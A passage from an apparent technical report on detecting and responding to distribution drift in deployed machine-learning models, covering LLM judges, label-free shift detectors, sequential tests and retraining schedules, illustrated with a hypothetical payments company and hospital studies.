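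Retained experience also made the agents less careful. They saved time by no longer looking up things they already knew, but they also skipped checks on the current task. On the database, they increasingly submitted answers without running a single trial query. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking. The tasks did not involve concept drift. Under drift, skipping checks could be more harmful, because a skipped check might have shown that the old experience no longer applied.

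*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does include drift. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and the table names and column formats change halfway through. The researchers compared each system's results with how it would have done if it had started every question afresh. Averaged over all the domains, the best system achieved only 25.4% of the possible improvement. It simply kept its whole history in context, and did better than systems with dedicated memory software. Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it after feedback had contradicted it.

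These were leading models in the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The results from the similarly named *CL-bench* (2026), in which models had to apply new knowledge from documents they were given, are probably out of date for the same reason. GPT-5.1 did best on that benchmark, solving 23.7% of 1,899 tasks.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) suggests one reason for such results. When the context gave familiar things a new meaning, openly available models often represented that meaning internally but failed to use it in their answers. The best closed models tested were also unreliable. In this report's terms, this is a mapping error, because the information reached the model but not the response, and more context may not fix it.

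Changing the weights can still be useful. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that a context has limited room, which old and new experiences have to share, and that using more of it costs more. Weight updates take up no room in the context, but they are expensive, and an update that helps with one task can harm another. They also cite an experiment with adversarial instructions in which updating the weights did better than adding to the context. The payments company could try a note first because it is cheap, then measure I(D;R) and the failures again with the note in place. If the model still confuses the three recognisable types, that is some evidence that it needs further training.

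### Evidence from language-model judges

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work at the company Hosho, tested some of Ashby's requirements directly on language models. They studied *judges*, models that check other models' output, and treated a judge as a regulator if something acts on its reports.

In one of their examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieves three passages and answers that they don't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price per square foot. The same answer would have been correct for other passages, so a judge that can't see the passages has a sensing shortage.

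Using seven public datasets, Kumar and colleagues varied the information they gave the judge while keeping the judge, its instructions and the scoring the same. In one experiment, three judges assessed 1,100 claims with and without the source document. They were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it did much worse without the source than the cheapest did with it.

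Kumar and colleagues did not convert these scores into bits, but a rough conversion is possible if we assume that half the claims are bad and that a judge is wrong equally often about good and bad ones. A verdict then carries about 0.02 bits about the claim at a balanced accuracy of 0.575, and about 0.27 bits at 0.795. A perfect verdict would carry 1 bit, so the source made a large difference but still left most of the uncertainty.

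Extra material helped only if it was relevant. On news summaries, a judge with the original article had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered this to 0.618, apparently because the judge flagged true sentences that the added summary left out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. In another experiment, when the judge received only the most relevant 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms.

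They then let a model revise its answers in response to the judge's reports, and scored the revisions automatically. The table gives the percentage correct before and after one round of revision. "Instructions" are requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a required length.

| | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
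| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report from an automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction-following tasks, uninformed feedback was much worse than no feedback. With uninformed feedback, the model fixed 90 constraints but broke 331 that it had already satisfied. When simply asked to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller experiment, the damage kept growing over three rounds. The uninformed judge in these trials saw neither the original request nor its constraints, an unusually severe handicap. When it saw a version of the request without the constraints, its feedback still did nearly as much harm. On arithmetic, the loss from uninformed feedback could have been due to chance, and simply asking the model to revise did the most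 damage.

The amount of information in a report didn't determine how much it helped. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.32 bits, and the judge's scores had an entropy of 1.56 bits. Revising in response to these scores helped less than revising without any report. Lists of specific faults can carry more information, but they did not consistently help more. The automatic checker produced fewer different reports than any other source of such lists, and its reports helped most because they were accurate. This fits the mod-4 example, where a full 2 bits did no good.

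Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the experiments, and tested 81 of them. Of these, 32 met the preset standard, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The successful predictions were mostly qualitative, such as that judges do better with the source and that acting on an uninformed judge's reports does harm. Most of the quantitative predictions from the theory failed. For example, they predicted a rank correlation of at least 0.15 between the variety of possible answers to a question and how much the source would help, but found −0.10. Some related tests were weak because most questions had the maximum score on the entropy measure.

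The researchers kept their predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm when the predictions were written. The main comparison of judges relies on labels that came with the dataset, and the revision results for instructions and arithmetic rely on automatic checks, so these findings are harder to dispute. They support using Ashby's framework to ask what information a model is missing, but give little support to using entropy to predict which individual cases it will get wrong.

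## Detecting that the environment has moved beyond the model

To estimate its shortfall, the payments company needs a fresh sample of cases that staff have labeled with their true types. Staff can't label all 10,000 cases a day, so the company wants a sign that the model is out of date that comes earlier and takes less work.

Anyone who maintains a model is also a regulator. The disturbance is a change in the environment, updating the model is one possible response, and the outcome is the model's failure rate. A *cause-controlled* regulator senses the disturbance itself, like Conant and Ashby's cow in icy air. Monitoring a model's inputs is an attempt at this kind of control. An *error-controlled* regulator, like the thermostat in the water bath, senses only the resulting error, as a maintainer does when monitoring the model's mistakes.

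Ashby's argument that error control can't be perfect applies here, because the company learns about a new type of payment only after the model has mishandled some. Monitoring inputs might give a warning before any customer suffers, but it would also flag many unfamiliar inputs that need no new response and miss some situations that need one but have familiar inputs.

### Comparing old cases with new ones

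A *two-sample test* compares cases from before and after a possible change. It gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed.

For a single numerical feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of old cases and the share of new cases that fall below each possible value, and uses the largest gap between the two shares. For many features at once, the *maximum mean discrepancy* adds the average similarity between pairs of old cases to the average similarity between pairs of new cases, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an old case and a new one. Another option is to train a *domain classifier*, a model that predicts whether a case is old or new. If it does better than chance on cases it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ.

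For categories, there is the chi-squared test. The payments company could apply it to the procedures its model chooses, which requires no labels. Suppose it compares one day at release with one day six months later:

| Procedures | Times chosen at release, each | Times chosen six months later, each | Expected on both days if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that the model now also gives to a new type | 1,250 | 1,400 | 1,325 |
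| The other four | 1,250 | 1,100 | 1,175 |

The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all 16 counts:

8 × 75²/1,325 + 8 × 75²/1,175 = 34.0 + 38.3 = 72.3.

With eight procedures, chance would produce a value above 14.1 only 5% of the time, and a value as high as 72.3 less than once in a trillion trials. With 1,000 cases from each day, the test would detect a change of this size about 45% of the time.

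The full test leaves no doubt that something has changed, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong. The statistic would also be 72.3 if no new types had appeared and four of the old types had each grown to 14% of cases while the others each fell to 11%. The model would handle all of those cases correctly.

The statistic can also be zero when the model is making many errors. Suppose the four old types that the model confuses with new ones had each shrunk to 9.5% of cases, while the other four had stayed at 12.5%. Each new type makes up 3%, so the model would again choose each procedure 1,250 times a day. The statistic would be zero, even though 1,200 customers a day would still get the wrong procedure.

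Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many tests of this kind on two collections of small images. They simulated ten kinds of change, such as adding noise, rotating images and removing most examples of one class, and varied how many new images each test received. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier, and divided the usual 5% threshold by ten to allow for the number of tests. The table gives the share of changes this method detected.

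| Size of the change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Changes that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to find, and were detected 54% of the time with 1,000 images. The payments company could face a similar difficulty, because its new types make up 12% of cases. The researchers note that it is easy to construct a shift that disappears when a classifier reduces each image to a few numbers, but they expected such shifts to be rare unless an adversary causes them. That expectation is less reassuring for a company that handles fraud, because fraudsters may cause such shifts.

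### Shifts that do no harm

The tests in *Failing Loudly* also found changes that nobody had introduced. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, comes divided into training and test images, supposedly at random. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right than those in the test images (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this made no noticeable difference to the classifier. In another collection, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images from the other. The tests detected this shift, but the classifier was just as accurate as before.

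Business data can also shift without making a model worse. To compare retraining policies in *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) needed datasets in which a change over time does make a model worse. Three of the five candidates failed the screening, including a set of 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, with 428 features. Between the earlier and later halves of that set, 190 features shifted at p < 0.001, when chance alone would produce fewer than one. Yet the model's performance either didn't fall or fell only for some choices of period.

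Sample size may explain much of this. If each half contains about 295,000 transactions, a gap of about half a percentage point between the two distributions is enough to give p < 0.001. A low p-value is evidence that a feature has changed by some amount, and with this much data even a change too small to matter can produce one.

Retraining whenever a test detects a shift can waste a lot of money. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) argue that shift detectors don't account for the cost of retraining and trigger it far too often when it is expensive.

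Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones using a few labels. A domain classifier picks out the cases it most confidently identifies as new, people label them, and the team checks whether the model got them right. In their experiments, this gave a good indication of the model's accuracy with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than cases.

For the payments company, this would work well for three of the four new types. Their inputs never occurred at release, so a domain classifier could identify them with confidence, and staff would soon find that the model was mishandling every one. It would not work for the frauds that look like type 8. Inputs of that kind made up 12.5% of cases at release and 14% six months later. Given equal samples from the two dates, the classifier could assign such an input only a 53% probability of coming from the later sample, and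 it would assign the same probability to thousands of harmless cases.

### Monitoring the error rate

If the company learns the right answers soon enough, it can monitor mistakes directly. A well-known method, ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing"), keeps a window of recent results, recording 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part, and signals a change if their error rates differ by more than chance can reasonably explain. Otherwise the window grows.

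Dasari describes the limit as a *Hoeffding bound*, which caps the probability of a large difference between two averages. In a simple form, the two error rates must differ by more than

√[½ × ln(2/δ) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)],

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two parts and δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. ADWIN tries many splits, so in practice it needs a somewhat stricter limit.

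For simulated data, Dasari chose δ = 0.002 and a window of 500 cases. With 250 cases in each half, the error rate would have to rise by 16.6 percentage points to trigger an alarm. The payments model's failure rate has risen by 12 points, from zero. Detecting that would require about 480 labelled cases on each side of the rise, even if it had happened overnight. If staff check 100 cases a day, labelling the 480 cases after the rise takes about five days.

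A gradual rise is harder to detect. Suppose the failure rate climbs steadily from zero to 12% over 180 days. A window of 500 checked cases covers only five days, and the rate hardly moves in that time, so the alarm would almost certainly never go off. If the window could grow indefinitely, its two halves would first differ enough to trigger the alarm after about 107 days, when more than 7% of cases were already failing. When drift was gradual in Dasari's experiments with frozen models, ADWIN likewise triggered only 30% of the retraining that the budget allowed.

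On the fraud dataset, ADWIN had the opposite problem. In 51 of the 54 settings that Dasari tried, it used its entire retraining budget on false alarms before the drift was supposed to occur. Dasari blames the rarity of fraud, which made the record of errors very volatile. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because the Hoeffding bound holds for rare errors as well as common ones, if they are independent and their rate is constant. But fraud often comes in bursts, which would break both conditions. Some of the alarms may have marked real rises in the error rate that would have gone away without retraining.

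### Testing repeatedly

If a monitor tests fresh data every day and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. *Sequential tests* avoid this by limiting the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, however often the monitor checks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced one such method, which tracks the model's average error since deployment. It calculates a lower limit for this average and an upper limit for the error at release, and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the environment changes, but the method requires true labels.

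Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels required. A second model guesses the right answers for a large number of unlabelled cases, and a few true labels correct its bias:

estimated error = error according to the second model + (true error − error according to the second model, both measured on the labelled cases).

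Suppose the payments company's second model recognises the three distinguishable new types but not the frauds, so it estimates the failure rate at 9%. If it also estimates 9% for a labelled sample in which staff find 12%, the corrected estimate is 9 + (12 − 9) = 12%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though a good model makes it less noisy.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the images that a classifier received. At each step, the monitor got one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true average error crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method, which used both kinds of image, raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a method that used only the labelled images. A method that used only the unlabelled images never raised an alarm. In a similar test on a question-answering language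 model, the average error crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only method at about step 530. In most of these experiments, the researchers accepted a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is quite high. A company that wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer for a real one.

Averaging over the whole deployment also delays detection. If the payments model made no mistakes for 150 days and then began to fail 12% of the time, its average failure rate would take another 30 days to reach 2%. By then the model would have mishandled 36,000 cases. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart would add a risk of false alarms.

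A different kind of sequential test works like gambling. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give each new case a score for how strange it is, such as the distance between the model's prediction and the true answer. They then calculate p, the share of cases, including the new one, with scores at least that high. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler who expects strange cases bets on low values, and each bet multiplies the gambler's money by

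1 − (p − 0.5).

A case with p = 0.1 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and a case with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the probability of ever reaching 100 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 100. Reaching that amount can therefore serve as an alarm. Fourteen cases in a row with p = 0.1 would trigger it. The full method can also bet on high values of p or not bet at all.

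This test would also respond to harmless shifts, so WATCH gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs, which lets the test adjust to a moderate change in the mix of inputs. It also runs a separate test on the inputs alone to help diagnose the cause of an alarm. The paper's example is a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If slightly more young adults arrive, the input test responds but the main test adjusts. If the patients are much older than any in the training data, both respond. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, only the main test responds, which points to concept drift.

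With the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH detected concept drift in three datasets after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, while the method that tracks average error took 537, 603 and 803. The advantage was much smaller under a weaker standard that only requires false alarms to be far apart on average. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 cases, and the best version of the other method took 111, 154 and 193.

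Prinster and colleagues assume that the true answer arrives after each prediction, which is unusual for fraud. WATCH's diagnosis could also mislead the payments company. Three of the company's new types have unfamiliar inputs, but the frauds are concept drift, because some cases that look like type 8 now need a different procedure. Both tests would probably respond, and WATCH would attribute the problem to unfamiliar inputs. A team acting on this diagnosis might teach the model the three recognisable types and overlook the frauds.

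### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate a model's errors from unlabelled data, and each relies on something staying the same.

The simplest assumption is that the right answer for every input is unchanged. Suppose a model was 99% accurate on ordinary cases and 80% accurate on odd ones, and odd cases have grown from 10% to 50% of the total. Its overall accuracy should have fallen from 97.1% to 89.5%. This estimate needs no new labels, but the old data must include enough cases of both kinds.

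Under label shift, we instead assume that each answer still goes with the same kinds of input. Suppose a medical model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it now flags 31% of patients, then 30% of patients must be ill, because 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%. Its accuracy is then 87%. The calculation would be wrong if the disease had begun to cause different symptoms.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict how badly the first will do on each input. The second model only has to rank most of the bad cases above most of the good ones, so it doesn't need to be very accurate. They use labelled data to choose the level of predicted error above which a case counts as suspicious, then monitor the share of suspicious cases.

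Suppose that at release the second model flags 10% of cases, and the first model handled a fifth of these well. Then 8% of all cases are flagged and handled badly, and 2% are flagged but handled well. If the share of flagged cases later rises to 16%, at least 14% of all cases must be handled badly, assuming that the share flagged but handled well has not risen above 2%. This assumption protects the method from false alarms. The researchers don't claim that it always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests.

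The method suits models with known weak spots. In one demonstration, an image classifier did badly on men with blond hair, and the method raised an alarm after such pictures became more common. It did less well on changes the researchers had not designed. They trained income classifiers on census data from individual US states in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm is therefore informative, but the lack of one doesn't show that no harmful shift has occurred.

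*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that generates many variants of a model's last layer, all of which fit the training data reasonably well. On familiar inputs, the variants mostly agree with the original model. If some variant disagrees with it unusually often on new inputs, the training data did not determine the right answers for those inputs, and D3M raises an alarm.

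D3M and seven other methods were tested on small samples. The table shows how often some of them detected a harmful shift from 50 cases, with the acceptable false alarm rate set at 10%.

| Method | Heart disease, different hospitals | Re-collected photographs of objects | Tissue images, different hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
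| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

A test on classifier outputs did best in *Failing Loudly*, but on the photographs it was hardly better than raising alarms at random. Disagreement methods did much better, though D3M's results on heart disease varied widely between runs. Unlike Detectron, D3M doesn't need the original training data after deployment, which is useful when the data are medical records. On hospital records, D3M also raised few alarms in later years when the model's accuracy had barely changed.

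D3M's theoretical guarantee assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M can fail even when this assumption holds. It fails when the variants can disagree with the original model at least as much on the old inputs as on the new ones. The greatest disagreement then doesn't rise, even though the model may be getting worse, and D3M detects the shift about as rarely as it raises false alarms. Collecting more data doesn't help, but starting from a more accurate model makes this failure less likely.

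*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticizes WATCH, D3M and the method of Amoukou and colleagues as statistical tools that include no procedure for deciding what to do after an alarm.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal every harmful change

No label-free detector can find every harmful shift, because a shift can make the model's answers wrong without changing anything the detector can observe. The payments company's 1,400 daily cases that look like type 8 could all be first transfers to new payees, which the model handles correctly, or 300 of them could be frauds. The inputs would be the same either way, and so would the model's outputs, confidence and internal computations.

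Any alarm that depends only on these things has the same probability of going off in both versions. If the company designs it to go off at most 5% of the time in the harmless version, it will also go off at most 5% of the time in the harmful one, no matter how sophisticated the detector is or how many cases it receives. This is the data-processing inequality again, applied to the detector instead of the model.

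The argument holds even without a sensing shortage. The mod-4 example had none, and a label-free detector would still miss the failures there. Label-free methods can work only for changes that leave a trace in the inputs, and someone has to assume, or check with labels, that the trace still means what it used to.

Ashby's cause control works for the cow because cold air on the skin reliably precedes cold blood, and because the cow already has suitable responses. A test on a model's inputs doesn't reliably show whether a new response is needed. It measures how often different inputs occur, which is relevant to H(D) but doesn't determine which situations belong in separate rows of the outcome table.

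### The four new payment types

The detectors would give the payments company quite different information about its 1,200 daily failures:

| What the company monitors | Three recognisable new types, 900 failures a day | Frauds that look like type 8, 300 failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clear evidence of new inputs, but not of failure | At most, slightly more cases that look like type 8 |
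| Procedures chosen | Small changes in frequency, which could be harmless | The same |
| Predicted errors, from a second model trained at release | Probably nothing, since the payments model made no mistakes at release for the second model to learn from | Nothing |
| Disagreement between variants of the model | Probably more disagreement, though this is not certain | No extra disagreement |
| Random cases, which staff label from the model's inputs | Failures found | Nothing |
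| Random cases, which staff investigate with other information | Failures found | Failures found |

Only the last method finds everything, and it is a form of error control, so some frauds will occur before staff find one. That number is fairly easy to estimate. If staff investigate a random 1% of cases, or 100 a day, about 100 frauds will occur on average before they find one, whether the frauds come at 10 a day or 300 a day. Investigating 2% of cases would halve this number, but no affordable rate would reduce it to zero.

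Unlabelled data can still help the company decide where to look. A test on inputs would quickly lead staff to the three recognisable types. They would need another reason to suspect the frauds, such as knowing that a mistake with a large transfer is expensive. If they investigated 100 of the 1,400 lookalike cases each day, only about 14 frauds would occur for each one they found. They would still need random checks elsewhere, because the next new type may resemble a different old type.

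As Ashby pointed out, small errors can provide enough information to prevent large ones, but this works only if the information arrives in time. If frauds begin at 10 a day, random checks on 1% of cases should find one after about ten days, well before they reach 300 a day. If a fraud is discovered only when a customer complains a month later, 9,000 will have gone through at the present rate before the first complaint.

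## How often to retrain, and what retraining cannot restore

In 1948 Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover after someone reversed its wiring. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet moved from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the others, which pushed their magnets. Depending on the settings, the four magnets either returned to the centre after a knock or swung further and further away.

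Each unit also had a 25-position switch, and each position gave the unit a different, randomly chosen setting. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch began stepping through the positions and stopped only when the magnet came back. The four switches together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection. The magnet swung away from the centre, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When Ashby reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

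Ashby compared this with an aeroplane's automatic pilot connected to the wing flaps the wrong way round. After a small disturbance, the automatic pilot would keep increasing the roll to the end. A homeostat would also increase the roll, but only until the roll was large enough to move its switches.

*Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) describes this arrangement as two feedback loops. The fast loop regulates with the current settings, and the slower loop changes those settings when the important quantities go outside their limits. According to *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), the slower loop acts only when the fast one has failed.

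A frozen model has no slower loop of its own, so the company that runs it has to provide one by *retraining*, which means training a new version on newer data and deploying it. Retraining is more efficient than the homeostat's random search, and the company can do it before outcomes leave their bounds. But the position of the homeostat's magnets showed immediately whether a setting had failed, while the payments company might not hear about a fraud for a month.

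### How quickly fixed models decay

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used a model to predict which emergency patients the hospital would admit, based only on what staff knew when the child arrived. They trained the first version on a year of records, then simulated the next five years with ten retraining schedules.

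The version they never retrained became slightly worse at ranking patients by risk, with its AUC falling from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its *calibration*, meaning how well its probabilities match what happens, got much worse. Adding up the patients' probabilities gives a forecast of the beds needed that day. The average error in this forecast rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted only about 38 emergency patients a day.

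| Retraining schedule | Average daily error over five years, in beds | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| Every six months | 3.53 | 0.840 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Every two years | 3.94 | 0.831 |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

The difference between weekly and monthly retraining could easily be due to chance. Retraining every six months did slightly better than every three, and every two years did better than yearly, so when the model was retrained probably mattered as well as how often. Much of the drift came after January 2022, when Covid-19 began to spread widely in Western Australia. A schedule that happened to retrain soon afterwards would have had an advantage it might not have in a different five-year period.

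A team that monitored only AUC would have seen little difference between most of these schedules. AUC was also a poor guide at a second hospital in Perth, which treats both adults and children. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the following six years. Its average AUC was slightly higher in those years than in training, but the average error in its bed forecasts rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds a day. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes an older example, in which seven models of kidney injury still ranked patients well after nine years, although their probabilities had become unreliable.

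Other medical models barely decayed. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for one trained on patients from 2017. Two studies of antibiotic resistance reached different conclusions. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* found that performance declined within 6 to 12 months and recommended retraining twice a year. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* found that a year-old model did about as well as a retrained one, in a place where resistance rates had been fairly stable.

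Malware detectors, which people actively try to evade, can decay much faster. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes an experiment similar to the payments example, in which researchers trained a detector on three months of files and tested it on each of the following months, up to month 14. The share of a month's malware that came from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18%. The detector caught 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families but only 70% to 96% from new ones. The AUC never fell below 0.998, but a threshold that should have flagged 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% in the worst month. With monthly retraining, the detector caught 99.5% of malware in the last two months, compared with 96.2% without it.

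Detectors for Android phones show larger declines. In *Moirae* (2026), the accuracy of an existing detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports 71% for the same detector on apps from 2021. The results differ much more for another detector, DroidEvolver, whose F1 score for 2021 was 60% in one paper and 14% in the other. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Each paper also introduces a rival detector, which creates some incentive to make the older ones look bad. In *McNdroid* (2026), detectors trained on apps from 2013 did much worse in later years, though their performance did not fall every year.

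Evidence from fraud and similar tasks is mixed. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fixed fraud detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retraining helped, but the best retrained version scored only 0.22 in the last period. By contrast, *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) reports a risk-assessment model that scored 0.87 over five later batches of cases, the same as versions trained afresh for each batch.

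The evidence of decay is thinner for language models. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) had six models rank possible drug targets, using decisions dated from 2021 to 2026. Their AUC showed no significant trend. A measure of precision fell by about 0.01 a year in two of the test conditions, but the decline was not significantly different from that of a simple ranking by trial history, so the later questions may just have been harder. We can't infer much from this about tasks that depend on current facts, where a fixed language model might decay much faster.

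*High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and colleagues found in 2022 that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. That suggests decay is common, but the examples above vary too much to support a standard retraining interval. A company with a few years of records can, like the Perth researchers, train a model on the earliest data and test it on all later data.

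### How much old data to keep

Whoever retrains a model has to decide how far back the training data should go. More data reduces noise, but older data may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

Suppose the payments company wants to estimate the typical payment, which rises by 1 cent a day. Each day's sample gives an estimate with a standard error of $10. Averaging the last n days reduces the standard error to 10/√n dollars. But the average is about n/2 days out of date, so it is too low by about 0.01 × n/2 dollars.

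| Days in the average | Noise | Error from old data, if the amount rises 1 cent a day | Error from old data, if it rises 8 cents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $2.00 | $0.13 | $1.00 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $4.00 |
| 400 | $0.50 | $2.00 | $16.00 |

The sum of the two kinds of error is smallest with a 100-day window for the slow rise and a 25-day window for the fast one. The best window length, n, is (noise/daily change)^(2/3), so when change is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long.

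The same power appears in a much more general result. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, consider someone who makes a choice in each of T periods. Every choice x has a cost f_t(x), which can change from one period to the next, and after choosing, the person receives noisy information about it. They define the total change as

V = Σ max over x of |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)|,

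so each period contributes the largest change in cost for any choice. They then take a learning algorithm meant for a fixed problem and restart it every Δ periods, so that it forgets most of what came before. Its regret, here the total extra cost compared with someone who knew every cost in advance, satisfies

regret ≤ ⌈T/Δ⌉ × G(Δ) + 2ΔV.

G(Δ) is the most the algorithm can lose in one stretch of Δ periods, compared with the best single choice for that stretch. The brackets mean rounding up. In the main case G(Δ) grows like √Δ, so the first term shrinks as stretches get longer, because the algorithm spends less of its time starting over. The second term grows, because no single choice suits a long stretch in which the costs keep changing. Balancing the two gives

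**Δ = (T/V)^(2/3)**, rounded up.

With T = 10,000 periods, the algorithm should restart every 100 periods if V is 10 and every 25 if V is 80. With these restarts, regret grows in proportion to V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

This result assumes that the costs are *convex*, which roughly means that they have a single valley, and that both the costs and their slopes are bounded. In the main case, each choice is followed by a noisy measurement of the slope. If the costs also curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, the best interval is √(T log T / V), so it shrinks only with the square root of V. Large neural networks don't have convex costs, so for them the formula is at best a guide to the direction of the effect.

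The company also has to know V in advance. If T is 10,000 and the company assumes that V is 1 when it is really 10, it will restart every 465 periods instead of every 100. In one of the cases that Besbes and colleagues work out, this makes the guaranteed limit on regret about 4.6 times as high, ignoring constants. If V grows in proportion to T, no method can bring the average regret down to zero. A company whose customers and fraudsters change at a steady rate should therefore expect a permanent loss, however well it schedules retraining.

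The payments company has less information than the theorem assumes, because it sees only the result of the procedure it used. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) covers that situation. With K possible actions, the interval is multiplied by (K log K)^(1/3), since trying more actions takes longer, so it is nearly three times as long for 12 actions as for two. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) adds a limit on how often the learner can get feedback. Its algorithm collects feedback only at the start of each stretch, which is closer to how a company trains a model and then freezes it.

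Most of this theory assumes that the algorithm keeps learning between restarts, which a frozen model does not do. I would therefore use the formula to think about how much old data to keep, and decide the date of the next release separately. The second Perth hospital may have kept too much, because each retraining used all the earlier records. Retraining reduced the average error from 7.4 beds to between 4.0 and 4.5, but the error still rose over the six years. There was no clear difference between retraining every three months and every six. Williams and colleagues suggest that the error rose because recent changes were too small a part of the accumulated data. At the children's hospital, where the training window moved forward, the weekly version's error fell from 2.5 beds to 1.8.

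### On a schedule or after an alarm

A company can retrain at regular intervals or wait until a drift detector raises an alarm. Dasari compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run allowed up to 5, 10 or 20 retrains. A new version took effect only after a delay, during which the old one kept working and no other retraining could start.

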